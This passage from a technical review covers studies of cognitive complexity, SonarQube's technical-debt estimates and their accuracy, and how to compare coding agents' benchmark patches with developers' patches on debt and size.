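| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

The score's correlation of 0.54 with reading time is respectable. It means that the score accounts for very roughly 30% of the differences in average reading time between snippets. The correlation with correct answers is close to zero, and in some experiments people did better on the higher-scoring snippets. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers made up for harder code by spending longer on it, which fits the time result. The brain scans covered only 12 snippets, too few to show much either way.

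The earlier *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In that study, 63 people, most of them students, each read up to eight Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from a pool of 50 taken from ten real systems. Readers said whether they had understood a method, and those who said yes then answered three questions about it. The study compared the 444 resulting evaluations with 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity but not cognitive complexity. No metric had a medium or strong correlation with any measure of understanding, and the strongest correlations were about 0.16. Even models that combined several metrics were off by about two minutes on average when predicting reading time, which averaged about two minutes and 24 seconds.

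The two results conflict less than they seem to. Scalabrino and colleagues analyzed individual readings and found that understanding varied slightly more between developers than between methods. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over readers first, which removes much of that variation. The two teams also used different correlation statistics, and 0.16 becomes about 0.25 on Muñoz Barón and colleagues' scale. A score might therefore help estimate how long a snippet takes the average reader but help very little in estimating how long it will take a particular person. *GazePrinter* (2026) points out that both scores stay the same whoever reads the code and however often they have read it before.

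### Does cognitive complexity beat counting lines?

Length is a more awkward explanation for the 0.54 correlation, because longer code takes longer to read and usually contains more branches. Muñoz Barón and colleagues did not compare cognitive complexity with simpler measures on the same snippets.

Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure*, made that comparison using the same ten datasets. They built a separate prediction model from each measure and calculated its prediction error. Cognitive complexity had the lowest average error for six of the datasets' 13 measurements of reading time, but for five of those six at least one older measure did practically as well. For the methods that Scalabrino and colleagues used, the average error was 50% of the mean reading time with cognitive complexity and 52% with logical lines of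 code. For readers' ratings, nearly all the differences between measures were negligible.

Cognitive complexity is still of some use, since it predicted about as well as the older measures, but those were already familiar and easy to compute. *An empirical study of the correlation of cognitive complexity-related code measures* (Lavazza, 2021) had earlier shown that a few traditional measures can reconstruct the cognitive complexity scores of open-source Java code fairly accurately. This suggests that much of the information in the new score was already available. Nesting may still matter in functions where the measures disagree, but the datasets contain few snippets that could test this.

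Experiments with larger functions have been very small. In *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023), three master's students with similar training fixed bugs in methods from two open-source Java projects. The repairs were trivial once the student had found the fault, so the time taken mostly reflected how long it took to understand the code. Models that predicted this time from code measures were off by about 30% on average, and including cognitive complexity did not substantially improve them.

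In *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (2025), Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues gave the same methods to seven undergraduates in Cyprus and found no correlation between any code measure and the time taken. When several students fixed the same method, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest. Kapitsaki and colleagues conclude that skill matters much more than code, and that the effect of code becomes visible only among developers of similar ability. That is plausible, but a study of seven students who each attempted eight methods could easily miss a moderate effect.

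Noise of this kind is a problem for the whole field. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, argue that it also explains why machine-learning models trained on readers' results have done poorly. Physiological studies don't give complexity scores much support either. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) summarises a later brain-scan experiment in which cyclomatic complexity had no correlation with mental demand, while lines of code and Halstead measures had a medium one. *NRevisit* (2025) compared complexity scores with brain activity recorded through the scalp and found only a partial match. How often readers went back to a piece of code matched the recordings far better, but that can only be measured by having people read the code.

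*Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of student software projects, reports cyclomatic complexity as a description of branching and explicitly not as a measure of how understandable the code is. The metric may also be a poor guide to how well AI models understand code. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), models that had to predict a program's output did not consistently make more mistakes on code with higher cyclomatic complexity.

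### The evidence thins out where the alerts begin

Most developers encounter cognitive complexity as a warning that a function has gone over a limit. SonarSource's default limit is 15 for most languages. Campbell explained on the company's forum that no scientific formula was behind it. The team first borrowed 10 from cyclomatic complexity, found that it produced too many warnings on open-source projects, and raised it until the results looked right. For C and C++, the same process led to a limit of 25.

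The default limit for cognitive complexity is 15 in Biome's *noExcessiveCognitiveComplexity* rule and 25 in clang-tidy's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity* check. For cyclomatic complexity, ESLint's *complexity* rule warns above 20 by default, twice McCabe's limit of 10.

The code in the reading experiments is far simpler than this. Half of the 427 snippets have a cognitive score of 2 or less, and half have nine logical lines or fewer. All four versions of `revenue` would count as fairly complex among them. Only two of the ten experiments included any snippet scoring above 15, and in one of those the highest score was 16. All the snippets scoring above 16 come from the 50 methods that Scalabrino and colleagues selected. The highest score there was 46, but at least half the methods scored below 8.

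Muñoz Barón and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to recommend a threshold. They advise keeping the score as low as possible, which goes further than their data. The correlations suggest that a snippet scoring 6 takes longer to read than one scoring 1. They don't establish that a function scoring 30 is much worse than one scoring 16, or that splitting either into helpers would save time. The students' bug-fixing experiments used methods with scores up to 43, but they had only ten participants in total and produced opposite results, so they don't settle the question. The relationship could well be stronger for long, deeply nested functions, since differences among very easy snippets are hard to detect, but nobody has tested this on a reasonable scale.

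SonarSource describes high scores as strong predictors of future defects. Reading experiments cannot test this claim because they end once the reader has understood the snippet.

### What the counts leave out

Names are the most obvious omission. Lavazza and colleagues' 2022 comparison describes an experiment in which 72 professional C# developers found defects 19% faster when variables had full-word names than when they had abbreviations or single letters. Renaming a variable doesn't change either complexity score or the number of logical lines, and it changes Halstead volume only if two names become one.

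Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed five developers about four of the methods. All five mentioned the quality of the names, but only two mentioned nesting and two mentioned control flow. Three mentioned the number of exit points, the places where a method can finish early, usually as a drawback. Campbell's rules add nothing to the score for early exits because she thinks they help, so the score's treatment of guard clauses reflects one side of a disagreement among programmers.

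A misleading abstraction is worse than a vague name, because the reader doesn't know that anything is wrong. If the helper in the last version of `revenue` were named `get_price` instead of `revenue_from`, the scores would be identical. But a developer working on the shop's invoices might reasonably call `get_price` to find out what a customer owes, and get 0 for every unpaid order.

Both metrics also leave out knowledge that a reader needs from outside the function. Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four lines of Java that fetch a cookie, write it to a log and attach it to a web request. The code has no branches, so its cognitive complexity is 0 and its cyclomatic complexity is 1, the lowest possible scores. A developer who has never used that library still has to look up whether the call that fetches the cookie can fail or return nothing.

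Neither score measures dependencies between functions and files. A call to another function adds nothing to either score, however much the reader must know about that function. In the C++ project whose maintainer wanted whole warnings to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, the version that sends only the first line through it has the same scores as the version the maintainer wanted. The copy patch left two login helpers that developers have to keep consistent. Their cognitive scores are 2 and 4, and would be the same if the helpers were unrelated.

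## How technical debt is estimated, and how accurate the estimates are

A cognitive complexity score has no unit, so a manager can't tell from a score of 30 what a function will cost. Technical debt tools instead report minutes of work, using a calculation that anyone can repeat by hand. Researchers have compared these estimates with the time people took to fix the code, with later faults and delays, and with the opinions of professional developers. The estimates did poorly in most of these comparisons.

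### Principal and interest

The technical debt metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who wrote in 1992 that "Shipping first time code is like going into debt" (Graf-Vlachy and Wagner, 2023, *The Type to Take Out a Loan?*). He argued that a little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code, but that the interest on old debt can outgrow the debt itself and bring development almost to a standstill (Molnar and Motogna, 2020, *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software*).

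The principal is the work needed to fix the problem. The interest is the extra work the problem adds to later changes until it is fixed. Suppose merging the two login helpers left by the copy patch would take 20 minutes, and keeping both adds 10 minutes to every change in how the project checks passwords. Merging them saves time overall from the third change onwards. If the project never changes its password checks, the merge wastes 20 minutes.

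Unlike a bank loan, technical debt may never have to be repaid. Graf-Vlachy and Wagner credit the researcher Klaus Schmid with distinguishing potential debt from effective debt. Effective debt includes only the flaws that hinder changes the team later makes, so nobody can fully identify it in advance.

Technical debt tools estimate only the principal, which is the effort needed to fix the problems they find. *An Overview and Comparison of Technical Debt Measurement Tools* excludes tools that don't try to estimate this effort, and SonarSource's *Metric definitions* for version 9.8 of its software defines technical debt as "a measure of effort to fix all code smells". If the estimate is right, a file with two days of debt takes two days to fix, but it may be no slower to work on than a file with none.

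### From violations to a grade

SonarQube, SonarSource's analysis tool, supplies the debt figures in much of the research. It applies a method called SQALE, short for Software Quality Assessment based on Lifecycle Expectations. One of the company's founders, Mallet, in *SQALE, the ultimate Quality Model to assess Technical Debt*, presented it as a way to explain the health of code in financial terms to people who don't program. The calculation has five steps:

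1. SonarQube checks the code against its rules. Version 8.2 had more than 550 rules for Java. It classes each violation as a bug, a security vulnerability or a code smell.
2. Each rule has a formula for how long a fix should take, usually either a fixed number of minutes or a number that grows with the size of the violation.
3. SonarQube adds up the minutes for the code smells. The total is the remediation time, which SonarSource also calls technical debt.
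4. It divides the total by the estimated time to write the code from scratch, at 30 minutes per line. The result is the technical debt ratio.
5. It converts the ratio into a maintainability rating from A to E.

| Rating | Technical debt ratio | Debt allowed per line of code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 5% | 1.5 minutes |
| B | Over 5%, up to 10% | 3 minutes |
| C | Over 10%, up to 20% | 6 minutes |
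| D | Over 20%, up to 50% | 15 minutes |
| E | Over 50% | No limit |

Dividing debt by code length makes sense because programs differ in size. *How does Technical Debt being calculated*, a thread on the company's forum, includes advice against setting a limit on total debt, because software for a rocket launcher will probably have more debt than software for a calculator.

The figure of 30 minutes per line is harder to justify. SonarSource's *Metric definitions* for version 9.9 gives it as 0.06 days, which is 28.8 minutes of an eight-hour day, and published ratios are consistent with rounding this to 30. In the forum thread *Where does the 0.06 days development cost come from*, a user asked for a reference and said half an hour seemed a lot for one line. The figure seems less odd if it also covers design, testing and documentation. But a coding agent can write 100 lines in a few minutes,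 and SonarQube will still count them as 50 hours of work.

Administrators can change the development time assumed for each line of code and the boundaries between the grades, as SonarSource's *Metrics parameters* explains, so ratings from two organisations are comparable only if the settings match. SonarSource used to call the maintainability rating the SQALE rating, which can confuse readers of older studies. The old name survives in the keys that programs use to fetch the measures, such as `sqale_index` for the remediation time and `sqale_debt_ratio` for the debt ratio.

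### A D for five lines, an A for a tangled method

*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) describes a five-line Java class from JSweet, a program that translates Java into JavaScript. The class breaks three SonarQube rules. It has a field that should be either a constant or private, the same field should be `final`, meaning that no code can reassign it, and a constructor has an empty body. SonarQube estimates that fixing these problems would take 35 minutes.

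For comparison, a 100-line file might have only one violation, a method with a cognitive complexity of 25, which is ten points over the default limit of 15. Molnar and Motogna give the formula for that rule as 5 minutes plus 1 minute for each point over the limit.

| | Five-line class | 100-line file |
|---|---|---|
| Remediation time | 35 minutes | 5 + 10 = 15 minutes |
| Estimated time to write the code | 5 × 30 = 150 minutes | 100 × 30 = 3,000 minutes |
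| Technical debt ratio | 23.3% | 0.5% |
| Rating | D | A |

Few developers would choose to maintain the 100-line file over the five-line class, which the professionals who assessed it for Borg and colleagues' dataset considered maintainable. The 100-line file can have up to 150 minutes of debt and keep its A rating, so if nothing else were wrong with it, it could contain a method with a cognitive complexity of 160. The complexity rule adds no debt for methods at or below its limit, so none of the four versions of `revenue` has any complexity debt.

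An A for code smells is even easier to keep across a whole project. Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Diffuseness of Technical Debt Items and Accuracy of Remediation Time*, studied 21 open-source Java projects, chosen partly because at least two of their three SonarQube ratings, for bugs, vulnerabilities and code smells, were below A. All 21 still had an A for code smells, so that rating can't be used to rank them, even though the estimated time to fix the smells ranged from under seven working days to 77. JFreeChart, the charting library with 77 days of debt, had about 94,000 lines. At 30 minutes per line, the code would take 5,875 working days to write, so the debt was 1.3% of the writing time.

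In small patches, by contrast, one minor violation can lower the rating. SonarQube rates recently changed code separately, and SonarSource's *Metrics definition* gives the example of a project with an A overall and a B for its new code. SonarQube estimates that a two-line fix, such as the one for the Django login issue, takes 60 minutes to write. One violation with an estimated repair time of five minutes would raise the fix's debt ratio to 8.3% and lower its rating to B, while a 20-line patch with the same violation would keep its A.

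### How long the fixes took

The estimated minutes are easier to test than the grade, because someone can fix the violations and record the time. Saarimäki, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019) did this with 65 novice developers and 15 Java projects in *On the Accuracy of SonarQube Technical Debt Remediation Time*. SonarQube generally overestimated the time, and its estimates were most accurate for code smells and least accurate for bugs.

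Baldassarre and colleagues extended that study to 81 final-year computer science students and the 21 projects. Teams of two to five chose which violations to fix, but had to raise their project to an A on all three ratings and cut its debt to two or three days. Each student recorded the time spent understanding and changing the code, but not the time spent running tests or repeating the analysis. Altogether, the students fixed 3,636 violations.

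The time taken was within 25% of the estimate for only 23% of the violations, and within 50% for 35%. The median error was 67%. On average, a fix took about 30% less time than SonarQube had estimated. These figures are based on reading the reported errors as fractions of the estimate. The formula printed in the study divides by the actual time instead, but it cannot produce some of the reported errors, which are far above 1.

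Some of this error probably comes from the students' records. In one project the median error over 496 violations was zero, so some students may have copied the estimate into the log. In another, the typical recorded time was close to zero. The students also worked through many violations of the same rule and presumably got faster. Baldassarre and colleagues expect that experienced developers would have been faster still, which would make the overestimate larger.

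In a third study with similar results, Lenarduzzi, Mandić and colleagues had 185 junior developers in two countries work on 23 projects in different programming languages. The developers never spent more than half the estimated time.

SonarQube's estimation error varies from rule to rule, so it can distort comparisons between two pieces of code. Among the 20 rules whose violations students fixed most often, SonarQube overestimated the repair time for 17. Removing commented-out code, which only requires deleting it, took 56% less time than estimated on average. The largest underestimate among the 20 was for the cognitive complexity rule. Simplifying an overly complex method took 32% longer than estimated, averaged over 160 cases.

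Because the error in these estimates differs by type of issue, it can reverse a comparison between two patches. Suppose one patch has 30 minutes of estimated debt, all of it commented-out code, and another has 20 minutes, all of it in a complex method. The first patch looks worse, but if the students' averages apply, it would take about 13 minutes to clean up and the second about 26. The complex method is also more likely to slow down the next developer, which neither estimate includes.

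### Faults, changes and delays

An inaccurate estimate of fixing time could still be a useful warning if code with more estimated debt broke more often or took longer to change.

Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi (2019), in *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults*, looked for a link between SonarQube violations and code changes and faults in 33 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They ran SonarQube on a snapshot of each project every six months. They then compared classes with at least one violation and classes with none, measuring how often developers changed each class and how often they fixed a fault in it, relative to its length.

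The study measured the difference between the two groups of classes with Cliff's delta. This statistic compares every class in one group with every class in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's class has the higher value, minus the share in which it has the lower. It is 0 if neither group tends to be higher, and 1 or −1 if the groups don't overlap. The difference was 0.06 in the expected direction for changes, and 0.005, which is practically nothing, for faults. With about 200,000 classes, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so the significance in the paper's title means little. Violations that SonarQube classed as bugs were not a sign that a class had more faults, and for more than 70% of the rules, SonarQube's severity rating did not match the effect on changes or faults.

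The result weakens the idea that a clean report means reliable code. It doesn't show that the violations are harmless, because most classes had no recorded faults, which left little for any measure to predict. More importantly, Lenarduzzi and colleagues measured how often developers changed a class, not how much longer each change took. Developers may change a class often because it is important, even if each change is easy.

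Paudel, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Lead Time*, came closer to measuring how long changes take. They studied six components of a large company's financial software over two years. For each month, they calculated each component's debt density (minutes of remediation time per thousand lines) and the average lead time of its tasks (time spent in development, code review and testing).

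If debt slows people down, lead times should be longer in months with more debt. The correlation between the two was positive in three components and negative in three, ranging from −0.41 to 0.55, and Paudel and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Each correlation is based on only 22 to 24 monthly values. With so few, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.4, in either direction, about once in twenty tries, and only the 0.55 is clearly stronger than that.

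The code in the study also had little technical debt. The average density was between 57 and 269 minutes per thousand lines, or debt ratios of roughly 0.2% to 0.9%, which is well within the A rating. An effect that only appears in badly neglected code would not have shown up. Paudel and colleagues also note that the influence can run the other way, since a team in a hurry may take shortcuts that shorten lead time and add debt in the same month.

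### What professionals thought of 304 files

Borg and colleagues asked whether the tools agree with experienced developers about which code is hard to maintain. They used an existing dataset in which 70 professionals from 17 companies had rated Java files on a four-point scale. At least three people rated each file, and the majority opinion counted. The study used the 304 files from open-source projects. The professionals considered 78% of these files maintainable.

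One study compared SonarQube's remediation time and debt ratio with two other published scores, with a machine-learning model, and with a plain count of lines. One of the two published scores, CodeScene's Code Health, combines 25 kinds of code smell in Java, such as very large classes and duplicated code, into a number from 1 to 10. Files that score 9 or above are considered healthy.

The other is the maintainability index, which Oman and Hagemeister proposed in 1992. Microsoft's simplified version uses Halstead volume (*V*), cyclomatic complexity (*C*) and lines of code (*L*):

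```
index = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) × 100 / 171)
```

Microsoft treats a maintainability index of 20 or above as good. The index depends mostly on code length. Doubling the number of lines lowers it by 6.6 points, not counting the effect of the accompanying rise in Halstead volume, while adding ten decisions lowers it by only 1.3.

Borg and colleagues compared the scores using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen hard-to-maintain file as worse than a randomly chosen maintainable one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

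| Measure | AUC | Limit for flagging a file | Flagged files that professionals also rated hard to maintain | Hard-to-maintain files that the measure flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model | 0.97 | Learned from the ratings | 83% | 81% |
| Code Health | 0.95 | Below 9 | 89% | 77% |
| Lines of code | 0.95 | Over 275 | 87% | 71% |
| Maintainability index | 0.89 | Below 20 | 64% | 55% |
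| Remediation time | 0.86 | 189 minutes or more | 75% | 50% |
| Average professional | 0.83 | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Technical debt ratio | 0.60 | Over 5% | 11% | 12% |

The debt ratio did worst by a wide margin. Only 11% of the files it flagged were ones the professionals found hard to maintain, whereas picking files at random would have given 22%.

As the five-line class shows, dividing by length makes a trivial violation in a tiny file look severe, and most of the files with bad ratings were small. The file with the worst ratio in the dataset was another small JSweet class, of about 28 lines judging by its ratio, with 31 violations for things like naming conventions and keyword order. The professionals considered that one maintainable too. They tended to dislike long files, but dividing by length removes that information from the ratio. Debt density has the same defect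 because it is the ratio on another scale, which is one more reason not to read much into the lead-time study.

Remediation time without the division did much better, at 0.86. Part of that score probably reflects file length, since Molnar and Motogna found a high correlation between a file's debt and its number of lines. Line count alone reached 0.95, so the violations seem to have added more noise than information, at least for predicting what these professionals would think.

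Tornhill founded CodeScene and is the main developer of Code Health, Borg leads the company's research, and Ezzouhri had been an intern there. All three had an interest in the result, which they disclose. Anyone can check the five-line class by hand, so the finding that SonarQube's ratio performs badly doesn't depend on trusting them. The finding that counting lines works as well as their own product goes against their interest.

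Borg and colleagues chose 189 minutes as the limit for flagging files because it gave remediation time its best result on these files, and the 275-line limit came from earlier work on the same dataset. The percentages in those two rows are therefore likely to be too favourable, which helps Code Health's competitors, since Code Health's own limit was the product's default. The AUC figures don't depend on a single limit, so Code Health and lines of code remain tied. Only about 67 of the files were hard to maintain, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.97 is too small to matter.

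The files are also old Java code. One of the five projects, the diagram editor ArgoUML, dates from 1998, and its product code had not changed since 2010. Nobody knows whether the same ranking would hold for modern Python written by an agent, where a long file might be long because of repetitive boilerplate.

A deeper problem is that the benchmark consists of opinions from professionals who read the files but did not have to change them. They disagreed substantially about 17% of the files, and an individual agreed with the consensus only 70% of the time on average. If developers are prejudiced against long files, a line count will match their ratings closely without predicting anything about the work of changing those files.

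### Reasons to use the estimates anyway

Most of this evidence counts against the grade and the ratio. The case against the remediation time is weaker, because remediation time matched the consensus about as well as an individual professional did. A researcher can also apply it to thousands of patches, whereas the dataset of professional ratings took about 2,000 individual assessments to build.

The estimates also come with a list of violations, such as a duplicated block or a method with too many nested conditions, which gives developers somewhere to start. This is Borg and colleagues' main argument for scores built on code smells. A line count may suggest splitting a 900-line file, but it doesn't show where. Some of SonarQube's rules are too trivial to be worth the time, but a team can see which ones and switch them off.

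Comparing two solutions to the same task also removes some of the error. If SonarQube overestimates the debt in both by a similar amount, their ranking doesn't change. This works only if the two have similar kinds of violation, so a comparison should report the main rules separately instead of relying on the total. Molnar and Motogna found that about 20% of the rules accounted for around 80% of the debt in the three applications they studied, so a short list of rules would cover most of the debt.

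The usual way to measure the debt that a change adds is to run SonarQube on the repository before and after it and subtract. Graf-Vlachy and Wagner did this for 2,145 commits and found a correlation of 0.73 between the debt a commit added and the lines it added. An agent that writes longer patches will therefore usually add more debt, even if its code is no worse line for line.

Dividing the debt by the number of lines, to correct for length, gives padded code a better score. Suppose either of the two login patches is applied to a 100-line file with 15 minutes of debt. If the copied function is too short for the duplicate detector to flag, neither patch adds any debt. The branch patch adds 2 lines and lowers the file's ratio from 0.50% to 0.49%. The copy patch adds 11 lines and lowers it to 0.45%, so the patch that leaves two functions to maintain gets the better ratio. Graf-Vlachy and Wagner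 instead kept the debt in minutes and included the lines added and the lines removed as separate variables in their statistical model, which makes it possible to check whether a patch has more debt than expected for its length.

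## Comparing an agent's patch with the developer's patch for the same task

A score for a single patch is hard to interpret. If an agent's patch adds 40 minutes of estimated debt, the agent may have written poor code, or the task may have been awkward and the file already tangled. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench help separate these explanations because each task includes the human developers' patch, so researchers can score both patches and compare them. They still have to decide what to count, and reasonable choices can give opposite results.

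### The paired design

The comparison works like this:

1. Take the repository as it stood just before the developers' fix, and scan it with a static-analysis tool.
2. Apply the agent's patch to one copy and the developers' reference patch to another.
3. Scan both copies with the same tool and settings.
4. Subtract the starting score from each new score, which gives the amount that each patch added or removed.
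5. Subtract the developers' amount from the agent's.
6. Repeat for many tasks, and test whether the differences lean one way.

If both scans cover the same files, the starting score is the same for both patches and cancels out in step 5. We still need it to know whether either patch made the code worse. Some researchers scan only the files that a patch touches, and two patches for one issue can touch different files, so the starting scores may not cancel.

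The usual test for step 6 is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Suppose an agent adds 20 more minutes of debt than the developer on one task, 15 more on another, 5 more on a third, 10 fewer on a fourth and the same amount on a fifth. The test ignores the tie and ranks the other four differences by size, so 5 minutes gets rank 1 and 20 minutes gets rank 4. The ranks of the tasks where the agent added more sum to 8, and the task where it added less has rank 2. A very lopsided split is evidence of a real difference, but four differences are too few to show one, because all four would point the same way by chance one time in eight.

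The matching effect size is the rank-biserial correlation, the difference between the two sums divided by their total. Here it is (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. A value of 1 means the agent added more debt on every task where the two patches differed, and −1 means it always added less. The correlation measures how consistent the direction of the difference is, not its size in minutes. It would be 1 even if the agent added only one extra second of debt on every task, so a study should also report the average difference, which is 6 minutes per task in this example.

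### Worse in total, better per line

Suppose an agent's patch adds 60 lines and 40 minutes of debt, and the developers' patch for the same task adds 20 lines and 20 minutes. Both patches edit a file that had 240 lines and 240 minutes of debt before either patch, and neither deletes anything. Of the agent's 60 lines, 40 are tests, which account for 5 of its 40 minutes.

| Way of counting | Agent | Developers | Which looks better |
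|---|---|---|---|
| Debt added, in minutes | 40 | 20 | Developers |
| Debt per added line | 0.67 | 1.00 | Agent |
| Debt per line of the whole file afterwards | 0.93 | 1.00 | Agent |
| Debt per added line, leaving out tests | 1.75 | 1.00 | Developers |

As with the copy patch, the whole-file measure favors extra length. The file started at 1.00 minute of debt per line, so the agent appears to have improved it even though it added 40 minutes of debt.

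When two patches do the same job, total debt is normally the right figure to compare. The project gets the same fix but takes on 40 minutes of debt instead of 20. The agent chose to write 60 lines, so dividing by length hides one of the faults the comparison should detect.

Debt per line is a better measure than total debt when the agent's extra lines do something valuable, such as handling a case that the issue described but the developers postponed. Comparing totals would then penalise the agent for doing more. Debt per line also makes sense when there is no shared task, for instance when a company compares a year of agent-written code with a year of human-written code. When there is a shared task, somebody has to check what the extra lines do to decide which measure is better.

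Scanning whole files is still a good idea if the researcher compares totals, because a scan of the changed lines alone would miss the complexity already in the function. For example, an `if` added inside two levels of nesting adds 3 points of cognitive complexity. If the function already scores 14, the total becomes 17, two points over SonarQube's default limit, and the tool adds 7 minutes of debt. The same lines add no debt in a function that scores 5.

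Researchers must also choose whether to score every patch or only those that pass the tests. Passing patches are the better choice for studying what ends up in projects, since few projects would knowingly merge a failing one. Including failures makes agents look worse, because unresolved patches tend to be more complex. *OmniCode* (2026) reports that they were far more complex than resolved ones in its benchmark. But each agent passes a different set of tasks, so differences in their average scores on passing patches reflect task difficulty as well as code quality.

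*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models from Anthropic and DeepSeek on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The static-analysis tool CodeQL showed a small but statistically significant difference when each model was assessed on all the tasks it had resolved. The difference disappeared when the comparison included only tasks that both models had resolved, partly because of lost statistical power. Of the 71 tasks that both Anthropic models had resolved, 66 were ties, and the other five are too few to reach significance even if they all favored the same model. The matched result therefore doesn't establish that the models are equal.

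Running an agent only once per task makes the comparison noisy, because the agent may write a different patch each time. If three runs add 10, 20 and 90 minutes of debt and the developers' patch adds 20, the agent's median equals the developers' figure, but its average is twice as high. The average better estimates the debt a project would take on over many tasks. Keeping only the best of several runs makes the agent look better than it would be in practice, unless the team would also generate several patches and choose the best.

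A scoring formula can also bias the comparison against the agent. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* divides the reference solution's score by the agent's on cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and lines of code, caps each ratio at 1 and averages the four. A solution twice as large as the reference on every measure gets 0.5, while a solution half as large gets 1, the same as a tie. An agent that produces one solution of each size therefore averages 0.75. The cap stops very small programs from dominating the results, but it also prevents agents from scoring better than the reference.

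### Ten agents from 2024

*Evaluating Software Development Agents* (Chen and Jiang, 2024) was an early study comparing agents' patches with developers'. It used 4,892 patches for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, from the ten agents ranked highest on the benchmark's leaderboard in August 2024. The best agent resolved 45% of the tasks and the tenth 23%, so all ten are weak by current standards.

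For the patches that resolved their issue, Chen and Jiang ran SonarQube on the affected files before and after the change. They recorded bugs, vulnerabilities, code smells, duplicated lines and cyclomatic complexity, and divided the last three by lines of code. They did not use cognitive complexity or remediation time.

| SonarQube measure | Developers, before and after | Agents whose figure rose | Agents whose figure fell | Agents with no change |
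|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 97, then 95 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cyclomatic complexity per line | 0.2691, then 0.2698 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Duplicated share of lines | 0.36%, then 0.36% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Code smells per line | 0.0188, then 0.0188 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The agents look good on code smells, and none of the changes in bug counts was statistically significant. On complexity, Chen and Jiang report small but significant increases for several agents and no significant change for the developers. This doesn't show that the agents added more complexity than the developers, because each group of patches was tested only against its own starting code. The developers' average rose by 0.0007, more than that of every agent except the July 2024 version of Amazon Q Developer. The developers' figures also include all 500 tasks, while each agent's include only the 116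 to 226 that it resolved, which were probably easier. For issues that at least one agent resolved, the developers' patches changed about 9 lines on average, compared with 24 for the rest.

The effect sizes also need careful reading. Chen and Jiang label the developers' effect on bugs, −1.00, "large", but it means only that every patch that changed the bug count lowered it. The count fell by only two, so at most two of the 500 patches changed it. For code smells, the effect is large and negative for almost every group, even though the developers' average is unchanged to four decimal places. The most likely explanation is that most patches add a few clean lines to a file that already has smells, which slightly lowers the number of smells per line. This supports the view that these patches seldom add smells, but gives little reason to think that they remove them.

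The rank test can also miss a harmful change. The share of duplicated lines in files edited by Gru, the top-ranked agent, rose from 0.32% to 0.57%, but the change was not significant, and the test result pointed towards a decrease. A few patches that add a lot of duplication can nearly double the average even if most patches lower it a little. The average matters more here because the project has to maintain all the copies.

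The reversal in the invented example also occurred with SWE-agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent lowered complexity per line from 0.2426 to 0.2357, the largest fall of all, and Chen and Jiang suggest that its patches may have simplified the code. But those patches added about 28 net lines each, against 1.6 for the developers' patches on the same tasks. Across all its patches, including failed ones, the agent added a net 640 files, while the developers' patches added one. New files with few branches would lower complexity per line without simplifying any code.

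Total complexity can also grow while complexity per line stays nearly the same. HoneyComb, another of the ten agents, barely changed complexity per line but added about 35 net lines per task, compared with the developers' 2.4. If the new lines have as many branches per line as the old ones, HoneyComb added roughly eight points of cyclomatic complexity per task, while the developers added less than one.

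However, Gru, AutoCodeRover and the older version of Amazon Q Developer changed significantly fewer lines than the developers. Patch size depended heavily on the software around the model. According to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), agents that follow a fixed sequence of steps changed 22 to 23 lines on average, compared with about 38 for developers. SWE-agent, which lets the model decide what to do next, averaged between 102 and 246 lines.

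### Other tools, current models and larger tasks

Models' patches can look far better than developers' under one analysis tool and about the same under another. Sun and colleagues also scanned the developers' patches, using CodeQL and CodeScene, the tool behind Code Health. CodeQL reported more problems after the patch than before it for 50.5% of the developers' patches, but for only 5.3% to 14.8% of the models', depending on the model. CodeScene reported a decline for 19.6% of the developers' patches and 15.8% to 26.3% of the models'.

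Sun and colleagues' only explanation for this is that the two tools measure different properties. A rate of one in two seems suspiciously high for small bug fixes, and it would be unwise to conclude from it that the developers wrote worse code. Between 72% and 94% of the models' patches had no net effect under either tool.

The most detailed evidence on current models comes from Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026). In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, they studied 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5. They work for Microsoft, which owns the coding agent they used, GitHub's Copilot CLI. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but 0.86 times as many when counting only code. Of the edits that the benchmark's tests did not require, 61% were tests and 13% were documentation, both of which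 a maintainer might well welcome.

Goel and colleagues counted a block of code as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. By this measure, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models did significantly better than the developers, and three versions of Gemini Flash did significantly worse.

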